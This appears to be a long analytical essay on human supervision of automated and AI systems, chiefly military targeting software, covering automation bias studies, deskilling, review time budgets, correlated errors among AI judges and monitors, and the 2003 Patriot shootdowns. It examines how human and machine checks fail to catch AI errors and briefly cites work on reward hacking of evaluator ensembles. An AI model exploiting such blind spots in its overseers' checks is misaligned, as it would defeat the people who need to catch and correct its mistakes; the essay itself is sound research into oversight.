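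Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people don't use it often, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching would be remembered without practice. The first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand and could draw on that experience, but their successors would have none. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but someone responding to an alarm can't do that.

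Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot usefully watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge considered another irony more serious. The owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check its work. To know what correct behaviour looks like at every stage, the operator needs special training or displays. And if designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, consider more factors and apply the criteria more precisely. The operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions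 seem broadly "acceptable". But if the owners use a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, it's unclear whose decision should stand when the operator and the computer disagree. Bainbridge concluded that the operator monitoring the computer has "an impossible task".

Supervisors can usefully correct a machine that makes better decisions than they do if they have information it lacks, or if checking an answer is easier than finding it. Someone who could never calculate the fastest route across a city may still know that a bridge is closed. Bainbridge's argument is therefore too strong as a general rule. It works best when the supervisor sees the same data as the machine and is worse at interpreting it.

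Armed forces sometimes accept this openly. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how American F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick for the few seconds when a catapult launches them from a carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, they should try to "remain out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely, and they stay responsible for the aircraft throughout.

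### Why a better machine gets less attention

If an officer reviews 50 recommendations a day from software that is wrong once in a thousand, the officer will see a mistake about once every twenty working days. On all the other days, careful checking will turn up nothing, so the officer will probably check less carefully in the second year than in the first week. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people relied on wrong advice more often when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

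Better software may reduce the number of mistakes even if the supervisor pays less attention. If software makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases and an alert supervisor catches 80 per cent of them, 20 get through. If better software makes 10 mistakes and a bored supervisor catches only 20 per cent, 8 get through. The second supervisor has much less control, but the army attacks fewer wrong targets. Anyone who cares only about the number of mistakes should prefer the second arrangement, at least while the software stays this good.

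But the software may not stay this good. If the army moves to a new region, or the enemy learns how to fool the sensors, it could go back to making 100 mistakes in 1,000. The bored supervisor would then let 80 through, four times as many as the alert one did. An attentive supervisor is partly insurance against such changes, but years of good performance make that insurance look like a waste of money.

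Bainbridge's main remedy was to make systems fail obviously and raise an alarm about unusual changes. Otherwise, an automatic system can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too serious to offset. This remedy works better for a boiler than for a list of recommended targets, because a wrong recommendation can look exactly like a right one. She also warned against keeping people alert by making the computer fail more often, since they would stop trusting it. Planted test cases might avoid this if supervisors knew to expect them.

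### What the flight simulations found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to miss what the machine does not report. The best-known early experiments used simple flight simulations. *Automation*, Skitka's 1990s report to NASA, describes one with 80 students. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while responding to 100 other events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, though they said the other instruments were always right.

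The aid was wrong 12 times. It failed to announce six events and gave false instructions on six others.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 that the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| False instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for those without it, and followed 65 per cent of the false instructions although an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen. Yet they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82 per cent on average when the true figure was 94.

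The last row of the table, which gets less attention, shows that the aid improved performance overall. Students who had it got about 11 more correct answers than those without it on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed on roughly one event in five. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equal, and an army might not accept one wrongful attack in return for two faster responses.

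Professional pilots made similar errors. According to Aviation Today (2000), Skitka's group also tested pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, in a cockpit much like a Boeing 747-400's. The researchers reminded them that five other indicators would confirm an engine fire. When the computer falsely reported a fire, almost all the pilots shut the engine down, although they later said that such a message wasn't enough by itself.

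In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka's group tried adding a second crew member, displaying the word "verify" beside each instruction, and telling students that they must check. None of these measures significantly reduced either kind of error. When the group explained automation bias to students, they followed 2.59 false instructions out of 6, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events, which suggests that it may be easier to teach people to doubt an instruction than to notice that one is missing.

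Making people accountable may not work either. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but that trying to make pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Perhaps careful pilots both feel accountable and check more, in which case naming a responsible officer won't necessarily make that officer more careful. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing evidence that had not been there, so an officer who honestly reports having checked a target may be wrong.

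We can't infer from these experiments how often a targeting officer would defer to a machine. The students were earning course credit, and no lives were at stake. Officers have more training and much more reason to care, which should reduce their errors. But the students had instruments they knew were always right, and an officer with a target list rarely has anything like that.

### When people trust the machine too little

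Newer experiments have used military tasks, and their results are less one-sided. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

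People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. People who got every practice round of the task right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. People switched more often after advice from a well-tested human analyst than from a well-tested algorithm, so some of the apparent deference to machines may be a response to advice from any source.

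These figures include switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them. Ten quick rounds are also too few for anyone to grow bored or to come to trust an aid through long experience, so the study is better evidence about first encounters with an aid than about long-term use.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI and were less than half as likely to trust a mistaken aid, according to Defense One (2026). This is encouraging, and training may well be the reason, though the researchers say they can't prove it. The cadets volunteered, and they took the test about two years after the public did, when many more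 people had used AI chatbots and seen them make mistakes. They were also students taking a twelve-minute survey, so the results may not apply to tired officers on a night shift.

The closest experiment to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the software rather than from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would do a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no sign of automation bias. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical writers often assume, without evidence, that officers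 will rubber-stamp whatever the machine proposes.

Shereshevsky is right about that, and the finding should make people more cautious about applying the results of the flight simulations to war. But he also stresses that it comes from a single study with clear limits. Soldiers who know they are in an experiment may take more care than they would after months of routine approvals. And distrust amounts to control only if people reject wrong targets more often than right ones.

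The effect of better interfaces is similarly ambiguous. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap between the software and the human officers. That is an improvement if people had been rejecting sound advice, but more detail could also make a bad recommendation more persuasive. To tell whether the detail strengthens control, researchers would need to test whether it raises approvals more for right targets than for wrong ones.

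### Do skills really fade?

The best recent evidence on skills comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting polyps. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years. Because the software was on for some days and off for others, the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided performance before and after it arrived.

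In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 unassisted procedures. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed.

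It seems unlikely that doctors with decades of experience forgot how to recognise an adenoma in three months. More plausibly, they had got used to the software's help and begun to look less carefully. If so, the study shows a change in attention rather than a loss of skill, and the doctors might recover quickly. The study could also show neither, because other things may have changed between the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and differences between patients as possibilities. The review found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

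Other researchers looked for the effect and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used such software. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before and 27.2 per cent after, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial does not rule out a modest decline, but its estimates for the experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a decline as large as the Polish study's central estimate. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, discusses a three-year, single-centre study by Okumura and colleagues that also found no decline. Doctors in that study who were already good at finding adenomas got better even without the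 software. However, the research team included some of the software's developers.

The medical evidence doesn't show that working with AI generally damages skills, but it may still understate the risk for military supervisors. Bainbridge thought that people build working knowledge only by using it and getting feedback. All these doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves, whereas an officer who only accepts or rejects recommendations no longer practises finding targets. Doctors can also learn from laboratory tests whether a growth was an adenoma, while an officer may never learn whether a target was the right one.

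Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skills by running the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, failing that, by practising on simulators. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so training should teach general ways of solving problems as well as fixed responses. This training is expensive, and supervisors of the most reliable systems may need the most of it because they get the least practice. Kahn argues that armed forces are unusually well placed to provide it, since they can make their people train and can set the rules they work under. They would have to keep paying for it even when the skills seemed to be hardly used.

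### A time budget

Even a skilled and attentive supervisor needs time. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, about 180 times the rate.

A smaller increase is enough to cause trouble. Suppose five analysts each spend six hours a day reviewing recommendations, or 1,800 minutes in total. If the software produces 60 recommendations a day, they have 30 minutes for each. If its output rises tenfold, the same five analysts have three minutes for each. The army would need 50 analysts to restore the original 30 minutes, but it may have bought the software to employ fewer people. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps using the Maven targeting system needed twenty people to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that had more than two thousand.

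What happens next depends on how the analysts use their 1,800 minutes. Assume that 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong and that a proper check takes 20 minutes and catches nine mistakes in ten:

| Recommendations a day | What the analysts do | Cases decided | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Check every case properly | 60 | 0.3 |
| 600 | Check 90 properly and approve the rest unseen | 600 | 26 |
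| 600 | Skim every case for a minute, then properly check the 60 most doubtful | 600 | 16.5 |
| 600 | Check 90 properly and hold the rest | 90 | 0.45 |

In the second case, the software produces ten times as many recommendations and the analysts approve almost ninety times as many wrong targets, although they work as hard and as well as before. The whole increase comes from targets that nobody had time to check. The third case assumes that skimming puts half of the wrong targets among the 60 most doubtful.

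The last row shows that more output doesn't by itself destroy control. If every target must be properly checked before it goes ahead, the analysts approve few wrong ones however many the software proposes. But this adds 510 unchecked cases to the backlog each day, most of them correct, and commanders will want to clear it. Shereshevsky notes that armies have often left lawful targets alone partly because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. Holding unchecked cases would preserve some of that restraint, but only if commanders tolerated software that found targets faster than they could act on them.

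Bainbridge accepted a similar loss of efficiency. She argued that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and a speed the person can follow, even when a faster way exists. When a fault leaves only seconds to respond, she wanted a reliable automatic response. She argued that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

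### Weaker control or none?

Attention, skill and time can run short together. To stop a wrong attack, a supervisor has to look at the case, recognise the mistake and act before it is too late. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success and the steps are independent, the supervisor stops 73 per cent of wrong attacks. If each chance drops to 50 per cent, the supervisor stops only 12.5 per cent. Moderate declines in all three can therefore severely reduce the supervisor's control without eliminating it.

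In the earlier example of the drone and the border, these declines reduce *k*, the strength of the supervisor's corrections. With *k* at one-eighth, the wind would push the drone 8 kilometres off course instead of 1, but no further. The supervisor's aim would not have moved, so the screen would show the full 8 kilometres to anyone who looked properly, such as a rested colleague.

Supervisors can still lose control completely in particular cases, such as the 510 targets that the analysts approve without looking at them. But the commander can order the analysts to start holding unchecked cases tomorrow, or can switch the software off.

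So these routes normally weaken control, sometimes dangerously, but most of the damage is reversible. Attention can return after a scandal or a change of shift, and commanders can give supervisors more time by hiring analysts or slowing the software down. Skill is the hardest to restore. Once the last analysts with experience of finding targets by hand have retired, an army has to train new people, and the most convenient teaching material will probably be the software's own past recommendations.

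## Where does the supervisor get the standard for judging the machine?

An analyst who learned the job from the software's past recommendations might be alert and unhurried and still approve nearly every mistake the software makes. Some of those recommendations were wrong without anyone noticing, so the analyst has learned to see that kind of mistake as a good target. Having more time or asking a colleague with the same training won't help.

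John McDermid, a professor who directed a research programme on the safety of autonomous systems, writes in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) that a person needs time, knowledge and skill to override a machine. He adds that the knowledge should be available independently of the system. For example, a judge who receives a computer's recommendation for a prison sentence can consult case law. If the knowledge comes only from the system, human control "might be illusory", because the person will click "OK" to whatever the system proposes.

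The full argument has four steps:

1. To correct a machine, a supervisor must be able to tell when it is behaving wrongly.
2. Telling right behaviour from wrong takes a standard, something to compare the machine's output with.
3. If the standard comes from the machine, or from the data and methods behind it, the comparison can show only that the machine agrees with itself.
4. The supervisor therefore finds nothing to correct, however alert and skilled they are.

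Step 1 follows from what control is, because a supervisor who can't tell whether the machine is behaving as they want can correct it only by luck. Step 2 also seems hard to deny, although the standard can be unwritten. An experienced officer's sense that something looks odd would count as a standard, like the doubts that led the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov to disbelieve a missile warning in 1983.

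Step 3 is the one to examine, and it resembles an old problem in philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* cites Thomas Reid's remark that it would be ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, since he would say yes either way. In a more recent example from Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and counts the reading as correct. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is always right. She would have reached the same conclusion with a broken gauge, so she hasn't tested it. Melchior (2020), in *The persuasiveness puzzle about bootstrapping*, points out that someone who really wondered about the gauge would wait for an independent source, such as a dip stick.

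Step 3 is slightly too strong, because a machine's outputs can contradict each other. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* distinguishes a witness who merely claims to be reliable from one who gives a rich body of testimony that people can use to judge the witness. If targeting software places the same man in two cities at the same hour, an analyst can tell that something is wrong without outside evidence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply this idea to language models. If a model labels both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" as true, it has made an error. But a model that labels only the false statement as true is as consistent as one that labels only the true statement as true. Models trained to answer such pairs consistently look the most dependable, but because they rarely contradict themselves, this check catches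 the fewest of their errors.

A supervisor who has learned what is normal from a machine can notice when it breaks down and departs from its usual behavior. Step 4 holds for errors that are part of that usual behavior.

### How the machine comes to supply the standard

A machine most directly supplies the standard for judging it when it also supplies the supervisor's picture of the situation. In the journal Ethics and Armed Forces, Jens Hälterlein and Jutta Weber describe a screen from a demonstrator for the Future Combat Air System, a European project for a crewed fighter that flies with drones. The screen shows two vehicles from the air. The software labels one a Russian air-defence vehicle, with a probability of 83 per cent, and puts red squares around its "cannon" and "radar". Green ticks appear next to "RoE" (rules of engagement) and "SIGINT" (signals intelligence).

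The design should let operators see why the software chose the target, but Hälterlein and Weber ask how an operator is supposed to know that the object in the red square is a radar, or that it belongs to this type of vehicle and not another. An operator who knows what the vehicle looks like can compare the photograph with the label. This checks how the software classified the image. It doesn't show whether the image is out of date or the vehicle is a decoy, and it doesn't help with the green ticks. Operators can click for more background, but Hälterlein and Weber point out that if they do so for most targets, they lose most of the speed that justified the system.

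The software may also have to select what to highlight. On a busy street, it would probably mark only objects that score above some probability threshold. Operators can question a marked object, but they have little reason to look again at an enemy launcher that scored just below the threshold.

Wolfgang Koch, a computer scientist who works on the project's ethics, said in a 2024 interview with Ethics and Armed Forces that building the picture was perhaps less ethically critical than deciding and acting on it. But he thought the developers still had to find out whether the AI's picture was true. If the argument above is right, the picture is at least as critical, because a careful decision based on a false picture will still be wrong.

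The same software produces the label and the figure of 83 per cent, although the figure can seem like a second opinion on the label. The figure may also affect how sure the operator feels. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict incomes from personal profiles, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again, with 40 cases in each stage. The AI's average confidence was about 80 per cent. People's confidence in their own answers moved towards that level while they worked with the AI and stayed closer to it afterwards, although they had become no more accurate. At the start, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but the researchers could no longer detect this link once people had worked with the AI. People's confidence shifted less when they learned straight away whether each answer was right.

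This matters because supervisors with little time have to choose which cases to check. An officer who rechecks only the targets that feel doubtful may have picked up that feeling from the machine. If so, the officer will tend to skip the cases where the machine is wrong but reports high confidence.

Staff also learn what is normal by working with a machine. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had volunteers judge whether pictures of fictitious tissue samples contained more dark cells or more light ones. Half of them got advice from an AI that was right about most samples but always wrong about one kind, in which 60 per cent of the cells were one particular colour. In an experiment with 199 people, those with the AI misclassified 35 per cent of these samples, compared with 6 per cent for those without it. After the researchers took the AI away, people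 who had used it still got 18 per cent wrong, compared with 5 per cent for the others. Their answers were also biased in the same direction as the AI's on evenly split samples, which the AI had never classified. That suggests they had learned something from the AI and weren't just slow to start paying attention again.

Experience without the AI didn't protect people either. In another experiment, volunteers who first worked without the AI misclassified 7 per cent of the problem samples, then 37 per cent once they had its advice. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that a warning reduced the effect, but people who used the AI still made more errors than those who didn't. They also cite a case study in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions, apparently because they had guessed its criteria and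 adopted them.

Even so, most volunteers' answers were right after the AI was removed, so it had shifted their standard without replacing it. They had a simple written rule and could have counted the cells. An analyst has no such rule for telling a militant's courier from a man who visits a lot of relatives, so the machine's influence on the analyst could well be stronger.

Managers can also build the machine's past output into performance targets. Suppose reviewers rejected 2 per cent of recommendations last year, and their unit treats this as the normal rate. An officer who rejects 10 per cent this year will have to explain why, while one who rejects 1 per cent will not. Engineers can also turn past output into a standard by testing new software against the old software's approved recommendations. They could then reject an improvement because it disagreed with old mistakes. Kim, Garg and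 colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured a similar effect when they used one language model's answers to mark other models' work. Weaker models got inflated scores because some of their mistakes matched the marker's, and better models lost marks for being right where the marker was wrong.

Some supervisors have their own standard for judging the machine, but their job gives them no reason to use it. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, gives an example for the Modern War Institute. A cashier scanned a paperback for his mother and told her it cost over a thousand dollars. When she said this was absurd, the cashier shrugged and pointed at the monitor. The cashier probably also knew what paperbacks cost, but the job was to report the price on the screen. Hawkins adds that people with enough expertise to audit a machine's output rarely get the job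 of working with it.

### Operators who always agree with the machine

In the same Ethics and Armed Forces interview as Koch, Ansgar Rieks, deputy chief of the German Air Force until 2023, described a successful test of AI for planning operations. The AI had learned from simulations and exercises, and the operators who tested it said its suggestions always matched what they would have chosen themselves.

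If the operators are competent, their agreement with the AI's plans is some evidence that the plans were competent too, and that the AI hadn't just learned a bizarre trick for winning simulations. Rieks doesn't mention whether the operators wrote down their own choices before seeing the AI's. The evidence would be stronger if they had, since people easily believe afterwards that they would have thought of a good plan themselves.

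However, agreement between the AI and the operators can't show that they were right. The AI learned from exercises, and the operators had presumably trained on similar ones. If those exercises underestimated how fast an enemy can repair a runway, both would favour the same wrong plan.

If the operators would always have chosen what the AI chose, they would have made every mistake it made, and as supervisors they would have corrected none of them. Perfect agreement in the test therefore doesn't show whether the AI made no mistakes or the operators couldn't recognise them.

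This does not show that the air force had lost control, because the AI had probably learned its standard from people and the operators may have had excellent judgement. The risk would grow if the next operators learned planning mainly from the AI's plans. They would agree with the AI just as reliably, but their agreement would be much weaker evidence that its plans were good.

Rieks also had doubts, but about the AI's usefulness. The result "got me thinking", Rieks said, because an adviser that only parrots people is no help, and an AI that has gone on learning should sometimes make unexpected suggestions. But operators will find those suggestions the hardest to judge. After a bad outcome, Rieks thought, an operator who had followed the AI would be asked why they weren't experienced enough to distrust it, and one who had overruled it would be asked why they hadn't used such a great system.

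Rieks proposes that the AI should indicate how certain it is, that armed forces should expect it to make mistakes, and that people should always be able to override it. The override preserves the operator's authority. But if operators use the AI's stated certainty to decide when to override it, they are again judging the AI by its own output.

### A thousand nominated targets

A made-up example shows how much depends on independent evidence. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. A reviewer never rejects a correct target, and catches 80 per cent of the errors visible in evidence independent of the software but none of the others.

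| Wrong targets visible in independent evidence | Errors caught | Wrong targets approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 920 |
| 50 | 40 | 60 | 960 |
| 10 | 8 | 92 | 992 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |

The reviewer catches 80 per cent of the visible errors in every row. When the visible errors fall from 100 to 10, the number of wrong targets that get through rises from 20 to 92. Better training would hardly help in that case, because even a reviewer who caught all 10 visible errors would miss the other 90. If all 100 errors were visible, a reviewer who caught only 40 per cent of them would let 60 through.

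Approvals also rise from 920 to 992, which could easily look like an improvement in the software. Suppose a much better program nominates 1,000 targets, of which only 10 are wrong, all of them visible. The same reviewer catches 8 of them and approves 992 targets, 2 of them wrong. A commander who sees only that the reviewer approved 992 out of 1,000 can't tell this case from the one with 92 wrong targets.

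Investigators could tell the difference by independently checking a random sample of the approved targets. If they checked 50 of the 992, they would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong target in the bad case, and about a 10 per cent chance in the good one. But they would need evidence that the reviewer didn't have, perhaps from people on the ground, and collecting it could take weeks for each target.

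### Don't people always rely on instruments?

A pilot flying through cloud trusts the altimeter because she cannot see the ground, and nobody would say the altimeter has taken control. Supervisors who rely on software might seem to be doing much the same.

The difference is that people calibrate altimeters against known heights. Before take-off, for example, a pilot can check that the altimeter shows the height of the airfield. An army could do the same with a confidence score. It could collect 100 identifications that the software scored at about 83 per cent, and find out by other means what the objects really were. If about 83 were right, officers could take the score at face value, but if only 60 were right, they should trust it less. Officers who know this result have an independent standard for the score, even if they never see the test. The objection therefore succeeds wherever somebody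 has calibrated the machine under conditions like those in which it will work.

This is harder for some targets than for others. To test whether software recognises a type of vehicle, an army can park some in a field. To test whether it recognises members of an armed group, the army would need a list of known members and non-members compiled without the software. Strikes may also destroy the evidence. If analysts then record a dead man as a fighter because the software labelled him one, they are doing what Roxanne did with her gauge, and every strike will add another "correct" identification to the record.

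A supervisor's standard is independent enough if it comes from a source that is unlikely to be wrong in the same cases as the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Alston argued that nobody can show that basic sources of belief such as perception and memory are reliable without relying on them at some point. Roxanne, for example, has to trust her eyes to read the dip stick. If every standard needed another to certify it, nobody could know anything, with or without machines.

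### Can a second machine check the first?

Another machine could be such a source, but only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two programs use the same register to work out who owns each of 1,000 phones, and the register is out of date for 50 of them. Both programs will be wrong about all 50, even if different companies wrote them. If each program also makes its own errors on 5 per cent of the other phones, both will be wrong about only two or three of those. The second program therefore catches nearly all of the first one's own errors, but it would miss all 50 register errors even if it made none of its own.

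The supervisor can't find this out by comparing the two programs' answers. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a similar result for AI judges that give scores. If three judges each give a plan 7 out of 10, the plan may deserve a 7, or it may deserve a 3 and all three may have overrated it by 4. The scores are the same in both cases, so nobody can detect the shared error without outside evidence or a further assumption about the judges. Adding judges doesn't solve this. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), averaging more opinions removes random error but not shared biases, in human committees as well as in AI.

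Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. So as models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but become less useful for catching each other's remaining ones.

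Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors overlapped so much that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if the judges were independent. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 99.99 per cent for independent judges of the same quality. People often disagree about such questions, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. Even so, anyone who treated the models' unanimous answers as nearly certain would have been badly misled.

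Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then they both accept a false claim at the rate

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Suppose one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and another accepts 5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both models would accept 0.5 per cent of false claims. If the weaker model shared all of the better model's errors, both would accept 5 per cent. Using one way of reading models' internal states, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. In this example, those correlations would give shared error rates of about 2.9 and 2.2 per cent. Choosing a checker from another family would therefore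 help a little, but the shared error rate would still be over four times what it would be if the errors were independent. In the actual tests, which used models with other error rates, choosing a different family made even less difference. Both models accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims in pairs from the same family and 8.9 per cent in pairs from different families.

Engineers can do more by making the checks differ on purpose. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models translated programming tasks into precise specifications. When two translations of a task were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 10.07 per cent of the time if they used the same formal language, and 5.72 per cent if they used two deliberately different ones. On another set of tasks, the rate fell only from 25.23 to 21.88 per cent.

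None of these experiments involved targeting software. A radar and a camera probably share fewer errors than two language models that learned from much of the same text. A second machine can therefore limit the argument considerably if it uses different data and somebody has measured how often the two fail together. But that measurement again requires cases where people know the right answer from another source.

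### What if the machine is the better judge?

Bainbridge thought it was impossible for an operator to monitor a computer that makes better decisions than the operator does, and one could conclude that the operator should stop trying. In the Ethics and Armed Forces interview, Rieks mentions two aircraft that collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, in 2002. Rieks says their anti-collision systems would have prevented the crash if a controller under enormous pressure hadn't intervened, and that aviation now puts the technology first in cases of doubt.

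The controller's mistake is a good reason to take some decisions away from people. But people know it was a mistake because the aircraft collided, and they don't have to trust an anti-collision system to see that. Koch's example, an AI that beat a Go grandmaster with an unexpected move, also relies on an independent standard. Koch points out that restrictions to stop the AI from doing anything strange would have prevented the win. In Go, the rules settle who has won, and neither player can change them. But an air force that follows a surprising recommendation to bomb a particular bridge may never find out whether another plan would have worked better.

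The Go example shows that an independent standard can be worse than the machine's. An expert who vetoed the winning move would have exercised control and made a mistake. An army could reasonably prefer a machine with a proven record to a supervisor with a poor one. But this objection shows only that an army can sometimes do without the supervisor's control, not that the supervisor has it. Even then, somebody else must have tested the machine against real outcomes and must continue to do so.

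### Human law and machine facts

Even when the machine supplies every fact, the supervisor can judge a strike by the law and the aims of the war, which don't come from the machine. If the screen shows that a strike would kill one low-ranking fighter and twenty civilians, an officer can refuse it on those grounds using only the machine's own figures.

This limits the argument more than the other objections do. Step 4 is false of such an officer, who can correct the machine whenever its report shows it is about to do something unacceptable. An officer can also rule out some targets, such as family homes, whatever the software recommends. But these safeguards don't help when the report is false. If the screen shows an empty building and twenty people are asleep inside, the officer will apply the law conscientiously and approve the strike. Like the drone's supervisor with a faulty screen, the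 officer has the right aim but can't see how far the machine is from it.

Whether a supervisor's standard stays independent of the machine depends on how the supervisor learns it. Koch thinks software can already work out whether an action complies with the law and the rules of engagement, and Rieks says engineers can build ethics into an algorithm if ethicists give them clear criteria. Where the criteria are clear, a supervisor can also use them to check the machine. But proportionality has no clear threshold, so a new officer has to learn it largely from examples. If the examples are past strikes that the software marked with a green tick and other officers approved, the officer's moral standard will gradually come to depend on the machine as well.

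It also matters whose human standards these are. Williams (2021) argues in *Locating LAWS* that debates about meaningful human control assume a rational, Western, male supervisor and leave out what people know in the places where armies are most likely to use autonomous weapons. Even if one doubts parts of this critique, it has a practical point. People who live on a street usually know who their neighbours are without relying on sensors. If an army believes them only when they agree with the software, it loses one of its few independent standards for judging that software.

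## What do military cases show about supervisors losing control?

A supervisor can lose control of a machine because the means of intervening fails, the information is false, time runs out, or the standard for judging the machine comes from the machine itself. In real cases, these causes usually overlap. Many of the best-documented failures come from air defence because armed forces have relied on automation there for decades.

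### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each object on the radar by features such as speed, height and flight path. The crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

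On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew thought they were under attack. According to the British board of inquiry, they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed. They also lacked a full picture of the airspace because their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

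The crew's controls worked, and they could have waited to fire. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had, because its flight path was about to change. But the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew had trained on similarly generic threats and learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. So the computer gave them wrong information, and they had a poor standard for judging it. A better standard existed, since anti-radiation missiles normally come from aircraft and Iraq's air force stayed on the ground throughout the invasion. But on the fourth day of the war, the crew couldn't have been sure it would stay there.

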